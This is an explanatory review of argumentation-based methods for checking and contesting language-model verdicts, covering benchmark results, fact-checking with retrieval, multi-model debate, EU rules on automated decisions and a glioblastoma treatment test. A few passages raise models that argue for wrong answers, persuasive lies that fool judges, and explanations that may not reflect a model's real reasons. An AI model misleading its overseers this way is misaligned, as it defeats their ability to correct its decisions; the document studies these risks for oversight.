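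Comparing the estimated-start version with the model's stated confidence alone shows what the arguments contribute. At depth 1, adding the two arguments raised accuracy in ten combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in six, and never changed it by more than 4 points. On these claims, then, nearly all of the accuracy came from the model's first opinion.

### A test on debates

Han and colleagues published the most informative comparison in November 2026. They took 2,186 questions about the outcomes of real debates and discussions, removed any text that revealed the outcome, and asked each system whether a stated outcome was correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments, with its extended reasoning switched off. They also used a *decision model*, Perplexity Decider, which returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

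| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, depth 1 | 65.69 |
| ArgLLM, depth 2 | 64.64 |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38 |
| DeepSeek, chain of thought | 75.62 |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44 |
| Decision model alone | 76.99 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 1 | 78.32 |
| Qnt-Arg, depth 2 | 78.41 |

Qnt-Arg, the paper's own method, creates an agent for each speaker in the debate, gives it that speaker's words, and has it write an argument for or against the stated outcome. ArgLLM, by contrast, generates one argument on each side. At depth 2, each Qnt-Arg agent adds one argument supporting, and one attacking, arguments from the first round. The claim's starting score is the decision model's estimate, and an edge-weighted version of DF-QuAD does the rest of the calculation.

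ArgLLM scored about nine points lower than a direct answer, but it ran with the neutral starting score, its weaker setting in the original paper. A better starting score would probably not have closed the gap, since switching from a neutral start to the decision model's estimate added only about 4 points in Qnt-Arg. ArgLLM was also designed to check factual claims, which is a different task from predicting who won a debate.

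Removing the decision model's estimate from Qnt-Arg and merging its scores for validity and relevance each lowered its accuracy by a few points. With both changes, accuracy fell to 72.37 per cent, below that of DeepSeek's direct answer. This version has the same neutral start and merged scores as ArgLLM at depth 2 but scored almost 8 points higher. Most of that difference presumably comes from building the arguments around what the speakers said.

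Part of Qnt-Arg's lead also comes from the decision model. When DeepSeek's own estimate supplied the starting score, Qnt-Arg's accuracy was 75.30 per cent, lower than that of a majority vote over five DeepSeek answers. With the decision model's estimate, Qnt-Arg got 31 more questions right than the decision model alone. Most of that gain was on US Supreme Court cases, where accuracy rose from 76.6 to 81.0 per cent, still below the five-answer vote's 83.6 per cent.

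The evidence for the formula itself is stronger. Han and colleagues gave DeepSeek the finished graph, including the arguments, relations, scores and the decision model's estimate, and asked it for a verdict. DeepSeek was right 75.07 per cent of the time, 3.3 percentage points less than DF-QuAD on the same graph. It would have done better by repeating the decision model's estimate. This fits the *ArgGYM* results, in which models translated text into rules far better than they worked out the rules' consequences. Turning on extended reasoning might narrow the gap.

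### What counts as the right answer

Several of these datasets record who persuaded an audience. In IQ2, a series of public debates, the winner is the side that gains more support in the room. CMV, from an online forum, records whether a reply changed the original poster's mind. The Supreme Court and Wikipedia data record what judges and editors decided. Those decisions are closer to considered judgments, but they can still be wrong.

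One IQ2 debate was about whether competitive sport should accept performance-enhancing drugs. The decision model gave the side in favour a 0.385 chance of winning. Qnt-Arg's graph included two rebuttals arguing that emotional anecdotes might not win over undecided voters. These weakened two arguments against a win for that side, and the final strength was 0.526. Without them it would have been 0.492, below the threshold for predicting a win. The side in favour did win, gaining 19 points of support while its opponents lost 4. The graph therefore helped predict the audience's reaction, but this isn't evidence about whether sport should accept the drugs.

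Audience votes can be unsuitable labels for oversight, because a system gets credit for scoring a misleading speech highly if the speech persuaded the audience. Kovařík and Carey worried about such compelling lies.

### Retrieved evidence

Fact-checking datasets have labels closer to the truth. The usual approach to fact-checking is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. Argument graphs are a natural tool for this task because the passages may contradict one another.

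*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) turns each retrieved passage into an argument with a base score of 0.5. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then marks which remaining passages support or contradict each other, and the system computes the verdict using quadratic energy semantics. If no passage is relevant, the model answers unaided.

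In the original tests, ArgRAG beat both ordinary RAG and the same model without evidence in every setting, across three GPT models and two datasets. When Han and colleagues later ran it with DeepSeek on three other datasets, it did worse than ordinary RAG on all of them. The table gives results with ten retrieved passages. For the first two rows, the RAG column shows the best of four prompting methods.

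| Dataset | Model | No evidence (%) | RAG (%) | ArgRAG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth | GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 67.0 | 89.8 |
| RAGuard | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.5 | 73.7 | 80.4 |
| CONFACT | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.6 | 78.2 | 68.7 |
| AVeriTeC | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.0 | 78.0 | 62.3 |
| DeepFact-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 84.0 | 83.0 | 79.5 |

The quality of the evidence may explain some of the reversal. On PubHealth, the retrieved Wikipedia passages made ordinary RAG much worse than using no evidence, so discarding irrelevant passages could help a lot. On AVeriTeC, the evidence alone raised DeepSeek's score by 10 points. ArgRAG reduces each passage to a node with the same starting score, so it loses any indication of which passages deserve more trust. It also lets passages that agree support each other, so three copies of one news report can strengthen one another as well as the claim.

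The choice of formula seems to have mattered less. Zhu and colleagues found only minor differences between quadratic energy, DF-QuAD and the Euler-based semantics. Even a version that ignored the relations between passages beat the model without evidence. The full graph did better still, particularly on RAGuard, where the evidence comes from Reddit.

Han and colleagues propose Qlt-Arg for retrieved evidence. In this design, mentioned earlier, only the more credible of two conflicting passages attacks the other. DeepSeek receives all the passages, their credibility scores and a list of those in the grounded extension, and makes the decision itself. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. Given the passages alone, DeepSeek answered yes. One passage was a headline describing a burn, but according to the body of the same article, the cause was violent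 vomiting. The body had the higher credibility score, so it defeated the headline. When DeepSeek was also given the scores and the list, it correctly answered no.

Such cases were uncommon. With ten passages, the grounded extension contained every passage for 73 per cent of the questions in CONFACT, 82 per cent in AVeriTeC and 94 per cent in DeepFact-Bench. Because a list that accepts every passage gives the model no useful information, Han and colleagues also tried a filtered version, which uses Qlt-Arg only when the extension leaves something out and ordinary RAG otherwise. This version beat ordinary RAG in all six settings, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. They introduced the filter after seeing the unfiltered version's results on the same datasets, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

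On CONFACT, the unfiltered version did better, at 80.33 per cent against 78.23 for ordinary RAG. The list of accepted passages helped there only when combined with the credibility scores. With the list alone, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 76.72 per cent, perhaps because the list didn't show why a passage was missing.

Qlt-Arg takes its last two stages largely from ArgCheck, a fact-checking system also published in 2026. ArgCheck collects evidence, ranks the sources by priority, and uses the grounded extension to guide a language model's verdict. Han and colleagues didn't include ArgCheck in their comparison, so their results for Qlt-Arg are only indirect evidence of how well ArgCheck works.

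### Combining several models

Argument graphs can also combine arguments from several models. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small models each write up to three arguments for or against a claim, choosing the side of each argument themselves. The system merges the resulting trees, a stronger model (GPT-4o-mini) scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD computes the verdict. The paper uses the same three collections of claims as Freedman and colleagues.

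| Method | TruthfulClaim (%) | StrategyClaim (%) | MedClaim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, neutral start, depth 1 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| MArgE, GPT-4o-mini also scores the claim, depth 2 | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

Letting GPT-4o-mini score the claim itself raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, far more than any other design choice. As with ArgLLM, the arguments adjusted a verdict that the scoring model had mostly reached already. Merging the trees also raised accuracy, by 2 to 6 points over building a separate graph for each small model and taking a majority vote, when GPT-4o-mini also scored the claim and the graphs had depth 2.

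Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a debate in which one small model defended the correct answer, another opposed it, and GPT-4o-mini judged. MArgE at depth 2 beat every debate arrangement on StrategyClaim and MedClaim, but on TruthfulClaim the best debate arrangement was slightly ahead for all three pairs of models. Debate results depended heavily on which model took which role. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, debate scored 84.2 per cent in one arrangement where Llama defended the correct answer and 59.4 per cent in one where Phi did.

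The debates and MArgE differ in more than whether a judge or a formula decides the verdict. In the debates, one model always had to argue for the wrong answer, whereas no model in MArgE had to mislead anyone. MArgE's steadier results therefore don't show that it would stay reliable against a model trying to deceive it, and Ng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to questions with several possible answers. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini act as experts and each propose an answer. Their supporting and attacking arguments form a tree under each answer, and the system chooses the answer with the greatest final strength. ARGORA with DF-QuAD beat direct answers, chain of thought and three-way votes on four of seven benchmarks, tied with the best of them on one and fell slightly behind on two. Its largest lead was on TruthfulQA,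 a test of common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2 per cent against 82.6. On medical questions it scored 81.6 per cent against 82.2 for a vote. When the experts disagreed, evaluating the arguments corrected more answers than it spoiled on six of the seven benchmarks.

ARGORA can also override the graph's answer. A language model that cannot see the graph reads the discussion and picks an answer. If that answer differs from the graph's and has higher confidence, the system looks for a single arrow whose removal would make the graph produce the model's answer, and may then switch to it. With DF-QuAD, the override changed accuracy by at most half a point. It doesn't seem worth using for oversight, because the edited graph no longer shows the real reason for the verdict, which is that another model picked a different answer.

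### The price of a fair comparison

Building an argument graph takes many calls to a language model, and making several calls can improve accuracy even without a graph. Jin and colleagues compared ARGORA, which used three experts, with a vote among three answers. But ARGORA made more calls, because its experts also comment on one another's answers and another model scores every argument. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of calls.

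Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, ran such a test on a system that works similarly to formal argumentation but is not an instance of it. In their "Tribunal", two models quote evidence for and against a claim. An auditor judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side it was meant to help. A fixed rule then derives the verdict from the findings that survive. For example, the rule rejects a claim if at least one surviving finding contradicts it and none supports it. If no finding survives, the Tribunal abstains.

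Every method read the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims. A single small model got 186 right. The Tribunal alone got between 153 and 164 right, depending on which models filled its roles, because it abstained on almost half the claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict when it reached one, and the small model's answer otherwise, got 195 right. A majority vote over five of the small model's answers got 196 right at a similar cost. Adding the Tribunal therefore improved accuracy no more than voting did, but it left a record of quotations that someone could check, which a vote doesn't.

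### Accuracy and oversight

If using an argument graph reduces accuracy little or not at all, an overseer might well prefer the graph to a bare answer. Freedman and colleagues make this case for ArgLLM, whose verdict follows from arguments that anyone can read and change. Accuracy figures can support the claim that the loss is small, but they are much weaker evidence that the arguments are good, because a model can answer a true-or-false question correctly when two bad arguments happen to cancel each other out.

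Pavlíček and colleagues do not treat a correct verdict as proof of a valid finding, and they examine a sample of the findings separately. They cite work in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none. A tidy graph could have the same effect. Accuracy also does not show whether a system withholds a verdict when it should. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only unrelated passages, their systems still gave a verdict on 7 to 14 per cent of the claims.

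A graph can also help an overseer choose which answers to review, even if it is no more accurate than the model. In the debate data, Han and colleagues looked at the questions on which the decision model was at least 80 per cent confident, roughly 1,270 of the 2,186. Qnt-Arg reversed 58 of these answers, correcting 25 errors and introducing 33, so letting the formula decide slightly reduced accuracy. But the decision model was wrong on 43 per cent of the answers Qnt-Arg reversed, compared with 23 per cent over the whole dataset, which includes all the questions it was unsure about. An overseer with time to review only a few confident answers could reasonably start with those 58.

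## Contesting a decision by changing its argument graph

Finding a doubtful verdict is useful only if someone can then correct it. With an argument graph, a person can dispute one score or add one missing argument and recalculate the verdict, without retraining the language model or persuading it to change its answer. But letting anyone change the graph does not by itself make the decision contestable, because someone still has to tell good objections from bad ones.

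Leofante and colleagues divide contestability into four requirements: *explanations* that show people what to object to, *grounds* for the objection, *redress* for whatever the objection shows to be wrong, and *interaction* between the two sides, which could be ordinary conversation or structured messages.

In their loan example, where the bank's rules count any career break against an applicant, an objection to a refusal can have three different targets:

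| Target | Example of an objection | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|
| The output | I should have got the loan. | None, though one helps |
| The reasoning in this case | My break was parental leave, and the rules treated it as an interruption. | The steps from my details to the refusal |
| The whole model | The definition of continuous employment is too strict for everyone. | How the model treats applicants in general |

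Many explanation tools don't give enough detail for the second kind of objection. Some list only the features of an application that mattered most, so an applicant might learn that her career break counted against her without seeing the rule that turned it into a refusal. Other tools show people what they would have to change to get a different result. Leofante and colleagues object that these tools don't allow for the possibility that the decision was wrong. They also want explanations to be *robust*, because otherwise two applicants with nearly identical files could get very different explanations, and so very different chances to object.

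Redress for the parental leave objection could mean adding an exception to the first rule. For a model trained on data, it may mean some retraining. Leofante and colleagues cite FIND, a tool that shows users which words each part of a text classifier responds to. Users can switch off the parts that respond to the wrong words, and the model is then fine-tuned to work without them.

An argument graph fits the second target best because it lays out the reasoning in a single case. Leofante and colleagues argue that formal argumentation can meet all four requirements, but theirs is a position paper, and they say combining the existing pieces into a complete system will take considerable engineering.

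### The legal position in late 2026

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. One example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If the organisation relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such decisions, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

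*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that matter for lenders. In 2023 the court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In 2025 it held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, which comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations. In February 2026 the United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 with rules that permit most automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

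EU governments agreed in October 2026 on how they want to amend the data protection regulation. The amendments are not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to certain high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and only if the decision seriously affects the person. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that, unlike Article 22, it also covers decisions in which a human takes part. But it does not include a right to have the decision revised.

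It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the main obligations for these high-risk uses to December 2027. The Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed obligations, so it has probably applied since August. A bank might still argue that the right has no effect until the rules for high-risk systems apply.

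### What ArgLLM guarantees

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a gradual semantics should have if people are to contest its results. Both apply to graphs in which each argument has exactly one path of arrows to the main claim. An argument is *pro* if its path contains an even number of attacks and *con* if it contains an odd number. In the original loan dispute, the main claim is the refusal *a*. Argument *c* is pro because it attacks an attacker of *a*, while *b* and *d* are con.

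- *Base score contestability*: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it.
- *Argument relation contestability*: adding a new pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a new con argument never raises it.

Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD has both properties. This is a weak guarantee because it rules out changes in the wrong direction but doesn't require any change. A formula that always returned the claim's base score, whatever the arguments, would also have both properties.

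Saturation, the weakness of DF-QuAD described earlier, can leave a valid objection with no effect. Suppose the claim that an applicant will repay starts at 0.5, and two arguments attack it, each with a strength of 1. One is that she missed several card payments, and the other is that she has no income. DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0. If she then proves that the missed payments belonged to someone else with the same name, the strength of that argument drops to 0, but the claim stays at 0 because the argument about her income still has a strength of 1.

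This result is defensible, since a person with no income may well be unable to repay whatever her payment history. But an applicant who sees that her proof made no difference may give up before contesting the second argument, even though defeating it too would bring the claim back to 0.5. An interface should therefore show how an objection affected both the argument it addressed and the verdict.

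Freedman and colleagues note that quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of both properties, in which the claim's strength has to change. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 can still block a change. In the same example, the claim's strength under quadratic energy rises from 0.1 to 0.25 when the applicant adds her proof. She can see that she has made progress, but the bank would still refuse the loan at a threshold of 0.5. Neither version of the properties ensures that a good objection changes the decision.

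Changing an argument's score sometimes reverses the verdict. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, ArgLLM wrongly judged a general-knowledge claim to be false. A user noticed fallacious reasoning in the attacking argument and cut its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which reversed the verdict. If a claim starts at 0.5 and has one argument on each side, this cut reverses the verdict whenever the supporter's strength is between 0.5 and 0.9. With a supporter at 0.7, the cut raises the claim's strength under DF-QuAD from 0.4 to 0.6.

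The verdict depends on the size of the cut as well as on the fallacy. If the user had lowered the attacker only to 0.75, the claim would have ended at 0.475 and still been judged false. The two properties don't determine how much a fallacy should weaken an argument, so two people who agree about the mistake can still reach opposite verdicts.

### Working backwards from a desired strength

Yin and colleagues start with the strength that a person wants a claim to have and look for edge weights that would produce it. They call this the *contestability problem*. The arguments, arrows and base scores stay the same. An edge weight represents how relevant one argument is to another, and a person can dispute that relevance without disputing the argument itself. For example, a loan applicant might accept that she missed some card payments but say that this has little bearing on whether she will repay.

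Changing the weights cannot give a claim every possible strength. In a graph without cycles, the claim reaches its highest attainable strength when every support has a weight of 1 and every attack has a weight of 0. The attacks then have no effect, and the claim's supporters are as strong as possible because their own supports and attacks are weighted the same way. To find the lowest attainable strength, one gives the claim's own supports a weight of 0 and the attacks on it a weight of 1, then makes its attackers as strong as possible by the same method.

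Every strength between these two limits is attainable. Under the formulas that Yin and colleagues consider, a small change in the weights makes only a small change in the claim's strength, so moving the weights gradually from the lowest setting to the highest takes the strength through every value in between.

The interval can be wide, as the earlier repayment example shows. The claim there had three supporting arguments and one attacking argument, the missed payments. With all weights at 1, its strength under DF-QuAD was 0.492. Changing only the weights can give it any strength from 0.10 to about 0.89.

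The interval can also be narrow. Yin and colleagues introduce the problem with a recommender that rates a film at 0.827, while the user would prefer 0.3. No choice of weights produces that rating. The arguments that bear directly on it are two supporters with strengths of 0.168 and 0.125 and an attacker with a strength of 0.020. Under the formula in that example, removing both supports and giving the attack full weight still leaves the rating above 0.77. To reach 0.3, the user would have to dispute a base score or add an argument.

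To find suitable weights, Yin and colleagues measure how sensitive the claim is to each arrow. Their *gradient-based relation attribution explanation* is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as one arrow's weight increases:

∇ = ∂σ(claim) / ∂*w*(arrow)

In the repayment example, this rate is −0.4 for the attack and 0.072 for each support. Reducing the attack's weight by 0.01 therefore raises the claim's strength by 0.004. The attack's weight affects the claim more than five times as much as any one support's, so an objection from the applicant would have the greatest effect if it targeted the attack.

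The algorithm uses these rates to adjust the weights step by step:

1. Nudge each weight by a tiny amount and recompute the claim's strength, to estimate the rate for that arrow.
2. Move every weight in the direction that brings the claim closer to the target, in proportion to its rate.
3. Reset any weight that has gone below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat until the strength is within 0.01 of the target or 1,000 rounds have passed.

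If the search gets stuck, it starts again from different weights.

Yin and colleagues tested this on two sets of randomly generated graphs without cycles. Graphs in the first set had between 10 and 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size, and the researchers evaluated them with three formulas. Graphs in the second set imitated small neural networks, with up to 65 arguments and about 900 arrows. The algorithm reached the target every time. It rarely needed a second attempt and never needed more than four. Even on the densest graphs, the average time was at most 12.5 seconds.

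The 100 per cent success rate shows that the search is reliable under favourable conditions. Every target was the midpoint of the attainable interval, which is probably easier to reach than a strength near either end. The theory guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that the algorithm will find them. The tests also involved no real decisions or people.

### Why a target is not a reason

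The algorithm works equally well for any attainable target, whether or not the person who chose it is right. If the applicant asks for a strength of 0.6, the algorithm reduces the weight of the missed payments from 1 to about 0.73, and she gets the loan. If the bank asks for 0.3, the algorithm leaves that weight at 1 and cuts the weight of each supporting argument to about 0.39. The algorithm computes both sets of weights only to produce the requested strength, even though they look like judgments about relevance.

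The algorithm also changes the most influential arrows, which may not be the ones that are wrong. An overseer who saw only the final graph would find payment history slightly less relevant and no sign that anyone had worked backwards from the desired decision. In Leofante and colleagues' terms, the method provides an explanation and a form of redress, but it does not accommodate grounds for contesting the decision.

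A separate test of the grounds has to come before the program recomputes the verdict. The applicant should say which score or weight is wrong and why, and someone other than the two parties should decide whether she is right and how much the number should change. The program should then recompute the verdict without a target strength, and both sides should accept the result even if neither gets the strength they wanted.

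The sensitivity calculation is still useful for finding fragile verdicts such as the one in the repayment example, where reducing the attack's weight from 1 to 0.98 raises the claim to exactly 0.5.

### Is the graph a faithful explanation?

All of this assumes that the graph is the right thing to argue about. Freedman and colleagues say it is, because the graph faithfully explains ArgLLM's verdict. They compare it to a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by applying a series of readable rules. The rules faithfully explain the tree's output because the tree computes its output by applying them. ArgLLM likewise computes its verdict from the arguments and scores in the graph. By contrast, when a language model writes out its reasoning and then answers, the answer may not depend on the reasoning at all.

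However, Freedman and colleagues also say that a faithful explanation of a language model's output reflects the model's own "reasoning" and knowledge, and the comparison with a decision tree doesn't establish that the graph does this. The graph shows how the formula got from the scores to the verdict, but not why the model produced these arguments rather than others, or why it gave one of them 0.9. Suppose the model gives lower scores to claims by applicants from certain postcodes, so that an applicant's claim of parental leave gets 0.4 instead of 0.7. The postcode would not appear in the graph, and every step of the calculation would be correct.

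A defender of ArgLLM can reply that the graph determines the decision rather than explaining one the model made elsewhere. The model can affect the verdict only through arguments and scores that everyone can see, so any bias must appear in something a person can dispute. The applicant only needs to show that the evidence for her leave deserves a higher score, without finding out why the model chose 0.4. Appeals against human officials are similar, since they usually address the official's stated reasons rather than the official's psychology.

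This answer is convincing when one score is clearly wrong, but less so when a bias lowers many scores slightly. A score of 0.4 could be reasonable for a poorly documented claim, so nobody could detect the bias from a single graph. The bank would have to compare cases, for example by having the model rescore the same arguments with a different postcode in the file.

The claim's own base score is another difficulty. In the more accurate versions of ArgLLM, this score largely determines the verdict, but the model assigns it without giving any supporting arguments, so the graph offers the least explanation for its most influential number.

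The defence works only if a formula computes the verdict from the graph. In some of the systems described earlier, a language model takes the graph as input and produces the verdict itself, so the verdict can depend on things the graph leaves out. The defence also fails when someone extracts the graph from an explanation that another AI system wrote, since the stated reasons may not have caused the decision.

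### Two designs for objecting

ArgLLM-App, the web version of ArgLLM by Dejl and colleagues, lets people contest a graph directly. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and gets a graph of arguments with a confidence score for each. The user can change a score with a slider, or click a button to add a supporter or an attacker. The user can also type new information into a chat, and the app turns it into arguments and attaches them to the graph. Users can upload documents they trust for the model to use when it builds the graph.

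Dejl and colleagues limit the graph to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading people. But with the maximum of four supporters and four attackers per argument, a full graph would still contain 73 arguments, including the claim. Few loan applicants would read them all, so a tool for the public would need to highlight the arguments that most influence the verdict.

As described, the app does not ask users why they move a slider, and it serves one user at a time, so there is no second party to answer an objection. That is fine for someone exploring their own question, but in a dispute the bank and the applicant could each adjust the graph until it gave the result they wanted. A correction also affects only the graph where the user made it, whereas in ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), corrections prompted by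 one case carry over to others.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues give much more attention to the grounds in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025). They treat the AI system and the organisation that uses it as a black box, and ask whether the organisation can justify the decision under its own policies and the law. Justifying a decision is different from explaining it. An applicant's age may partly explain why a bank refused a loan, but it would not by itself justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law. The bank would have to show how the decision followed from an acceptable policy, such as a requirement that borrowers finish repaying before they retire.

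An appeal is a dialogue between the person affected, such as a loan applicant, and a representative of the organisation. The representative can begin by asserting the decision without giving a reason. The applicant can respond by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking for a reason. Suppose the representative then says that the applicant can't apply for a youth loan because she is over 18. The applicant could answer that people under 25 can apply if they are unemployed, as she is. The representative could respond that her identity card gives her age as 26.

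Each argument has to be stronger than the one it answers. Bare assertions are the weakest, and arguments based on the data the system used are generally the strongest, though people can dispute them if the data contain errors. The context determines how the others rank. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of strong enough replies, and fails if the applicant does.

A program could arbitrate only if the organisation listed in advance the kinds of argument it allows. Dignum and colleagues suggest several, including that the system relied on a false fact, that it applied the wrong rule, and that it gave a different answer to someone in the same position. Such a list would allow the program to test the grounds of an objection, which a slider cannot do. It would also give the organisation a good deal of power, since an applicant with a sound objection of an unlisted kind would lose.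 Dignum and colleagues accept that people might need to contest the list as well.

This design assesses justifications, so it doesn't depend on a faithful explanation of the model. But a decision made for a bad reason can survive if the organisation later finds a good one. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, the bank could still win the appeal by pointing to her age. Dignum and colleagues also envisage third-party audits, which could look for patterns that no single appeal would reveal.

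Their paper sets out a concept and reports no tests, although it mentions a prototype arbitrator described elsewhere. The two designs would complement each other, since a dialogue could settle whether an objection is sound and a graph like ArgLLM-App's could then show how the correction affects the verdict.

### Missing evidence from users

No published user study appears to have examined people contesting decisions through argument graphs. Freedman and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both leave user tests to future work. Leofante and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues as evidence that contestability can affect how fair people think an AI system is. But people might also feel better about a system whose appeals never changed anything, so perceived fairness is weak evidence of whether mistakes get corrected.

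A useful experiment would give people a mixture of correct and incorrect verdicts, each with its argument graph, and let them edit the graphs. Researchers would count how many incorrect verdicts people corrected and how many correct ones they made incorrect, then compare the results with those for people who saw the same arguments as ordinary text. Testing people who have a stake in the outcome would also be useful, since a loan applicant has little reason to look for mistakes in her own favour.

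## Argumentation in medical and other decision support

ArgEval builds its argument graphs once from general guidance and then reuses them. Without this reuse, a hospital that corrected graphs one case at a time might have to fix the same mistake for every patient it affected. Dejl, Williams and Toni presented ArgEval in July 2026 in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* and tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

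### From guidelines to a score

ArgEval does most of its work before it sees a patient:

1. A language model reads clinical guidelines in short passages and lists the treatments they mention. It links each treatment to the passages about it.
2. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against, and states when each argument applies. It can also add a second layer of arguments about the first.
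3. The model gives each argument a base score and turns its condition into a form that a program can check.
4. When a patient arrives, the model extracts the relevant facts from a written description. A program deletes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments beneath it, and computes the treatment's final strength with DF-QuAD.

For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves an "eloquent" part of the brain, which controls a function such as speech or movement, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which measures how well someone copes with everyday life from 0 to 100. Suppose surgery starts with a strength of 0.5 and has one supporter with a strength of 0.8, and this attacker has a strength of 0.9. Surgery ends at 0.45 for a patient who meets either condition, and at 0.9 for a patient who meets neither,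 because the attacker no longer applies.

For a new patient, the model only extracts the facts, and the program calculates the rest. A clinician can check a short list of facts far more easily than a page of reasoning. But if the model gets a fact wrong, the program may delete an argument that should have counted, and people notice a missing argument less readily than a bad one. Displaying deleted arguments in grey, with the conditions that failed, would make these errors easier to spot.

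### The glioblastoma test

Dejl, Williams and Toni used four guidelines from European, American and British bodies. The model found 179 treatments in them. The researchers kept the nine most specific single treatments that appeared in at least three guidelines. An oncologist judged that these covered the common options, along with some less relevant ones.

The researchers created 360 fictional patients by combining four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, three results for a genetic marker that affects how well chemotherapy works, and the patient's sex, which they included as a distraction because it normally has no bearing on treatment. A language model wrote a short description of each patient. The researchers then used a set of rules, which the oncologist had helped to write and had reviewed, to label every treatment for every patient as recommended, maybe recommended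 or not recommended. This produced 3,240 labels.

The researchers ran each method with two small open-weight models. The plain models scored each treatment directly from the guideline passages and the patient's description. An adapted version of ArgLLM built a new graph for each patient and treatment.

| Method | Labels matched, gpt-oss-20b (%) | Labels matched, Qwen3-30B (%) | Text generated (millions of tokens) |
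|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.8 | 86.3 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Adapted ArgLLM, 4 variants | 84.3–86.8 | 82.2–86.2 | 19.9–25.8 |
| ArgEval, 8 variants | 44.3–84.9 | 62.8–88.2 | 0.6–2.3 |

The best ArgEval variant matched 88.2 per cent of the labels, only about 14 labels more than the better plain model. It was also the best of 16 combinations of variant and model on the same patients, so the result doesn't show that ArgEval is more accurate. With gpt-oss-20b, every variant did worse than the plain model. It is much clearer that ArgEval reduces computation, because it doesn't have to reason afresh about nine treatments for each patient. The results vary widely because patients share general graphs, and a flaw in one of these graphs affects every patient to whom it applies.

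The scoring rule also makes the percentages hard to interpret. Scores from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matched "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". The ranges overlapped deliberately to allow for uncertainty in medicine, but a score of exactly 0.5 appears to match all three labels, so a system that gave every treatment 0.5 would get full marks.

In half of the ArgEval variants, every treatment starts at 0.5 and stays there if no argument applies to the patient. Those variants matched 69 to 88 per cent of labels, compared with 44 to 77 per cent for the variants in which the model estimated the starting score. Dejl, Williams and Toni suggest that treatments with high starting scores can still be wrong for particular patients. This explanation is plausible, but the scoring rule may also have widened the gap.

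A second measure avoids this problem by comparing each system's ranking of the nine treatments with the labels. A perfect match scores 1. The best variant scored 0.977, while the plain models scored 0.958 and 0.953. ArgEval can therefore put treatments in a sensible order, at least for cases as simple as these.

Real patients have other illnesses, earlier treatments and personal wishes. The labels also reflect a simplified version of current practice, and matching them is not evidence that patients would live longer or feel better. No clinician used the tool to make decisions in this test, and the researchers leave user studies to future work.

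### One correction, many patients

To test whether corrections carry over, Dejl, Williams and Toni examined one mistake by a middling variant that matched 80.1 per cent of labels. The patient was elderly and had a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The system rightly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable options, a longer course and surgery, above temozolomide, a suitable chemotherapy drug.

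Four arguments supported the longer course because of the patient's good general condition, and two attacked it because the short course usually suits older people better. The researchers raised the attacking arguments' base scores slightly and lowered those of the supporting arguments until the longer course's score fell just below 0.5. For surgery, the graph already contained the right objections, but the model hadn't identified that a tumour in the thalamus met their conditions, so the researchers rewrote the descriptions of two facts the model had to extract.

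After these changes, the system matched 87.8 per cent of labels across all 360 patients, about 250 more labels than before. Its ranking score rose from 0.965 to 0.978. An ArgLLM graph could also have been corrected for this patient, but the correction would not have applied to the other 359.

The size of the improvement depends a lot on how the researchers generated the synthetic patients. A third have a tumour in the thalamus and half are 75 or older, so correcting this case was likely to help many others. The researchers also knew the right answer and tried only one case.

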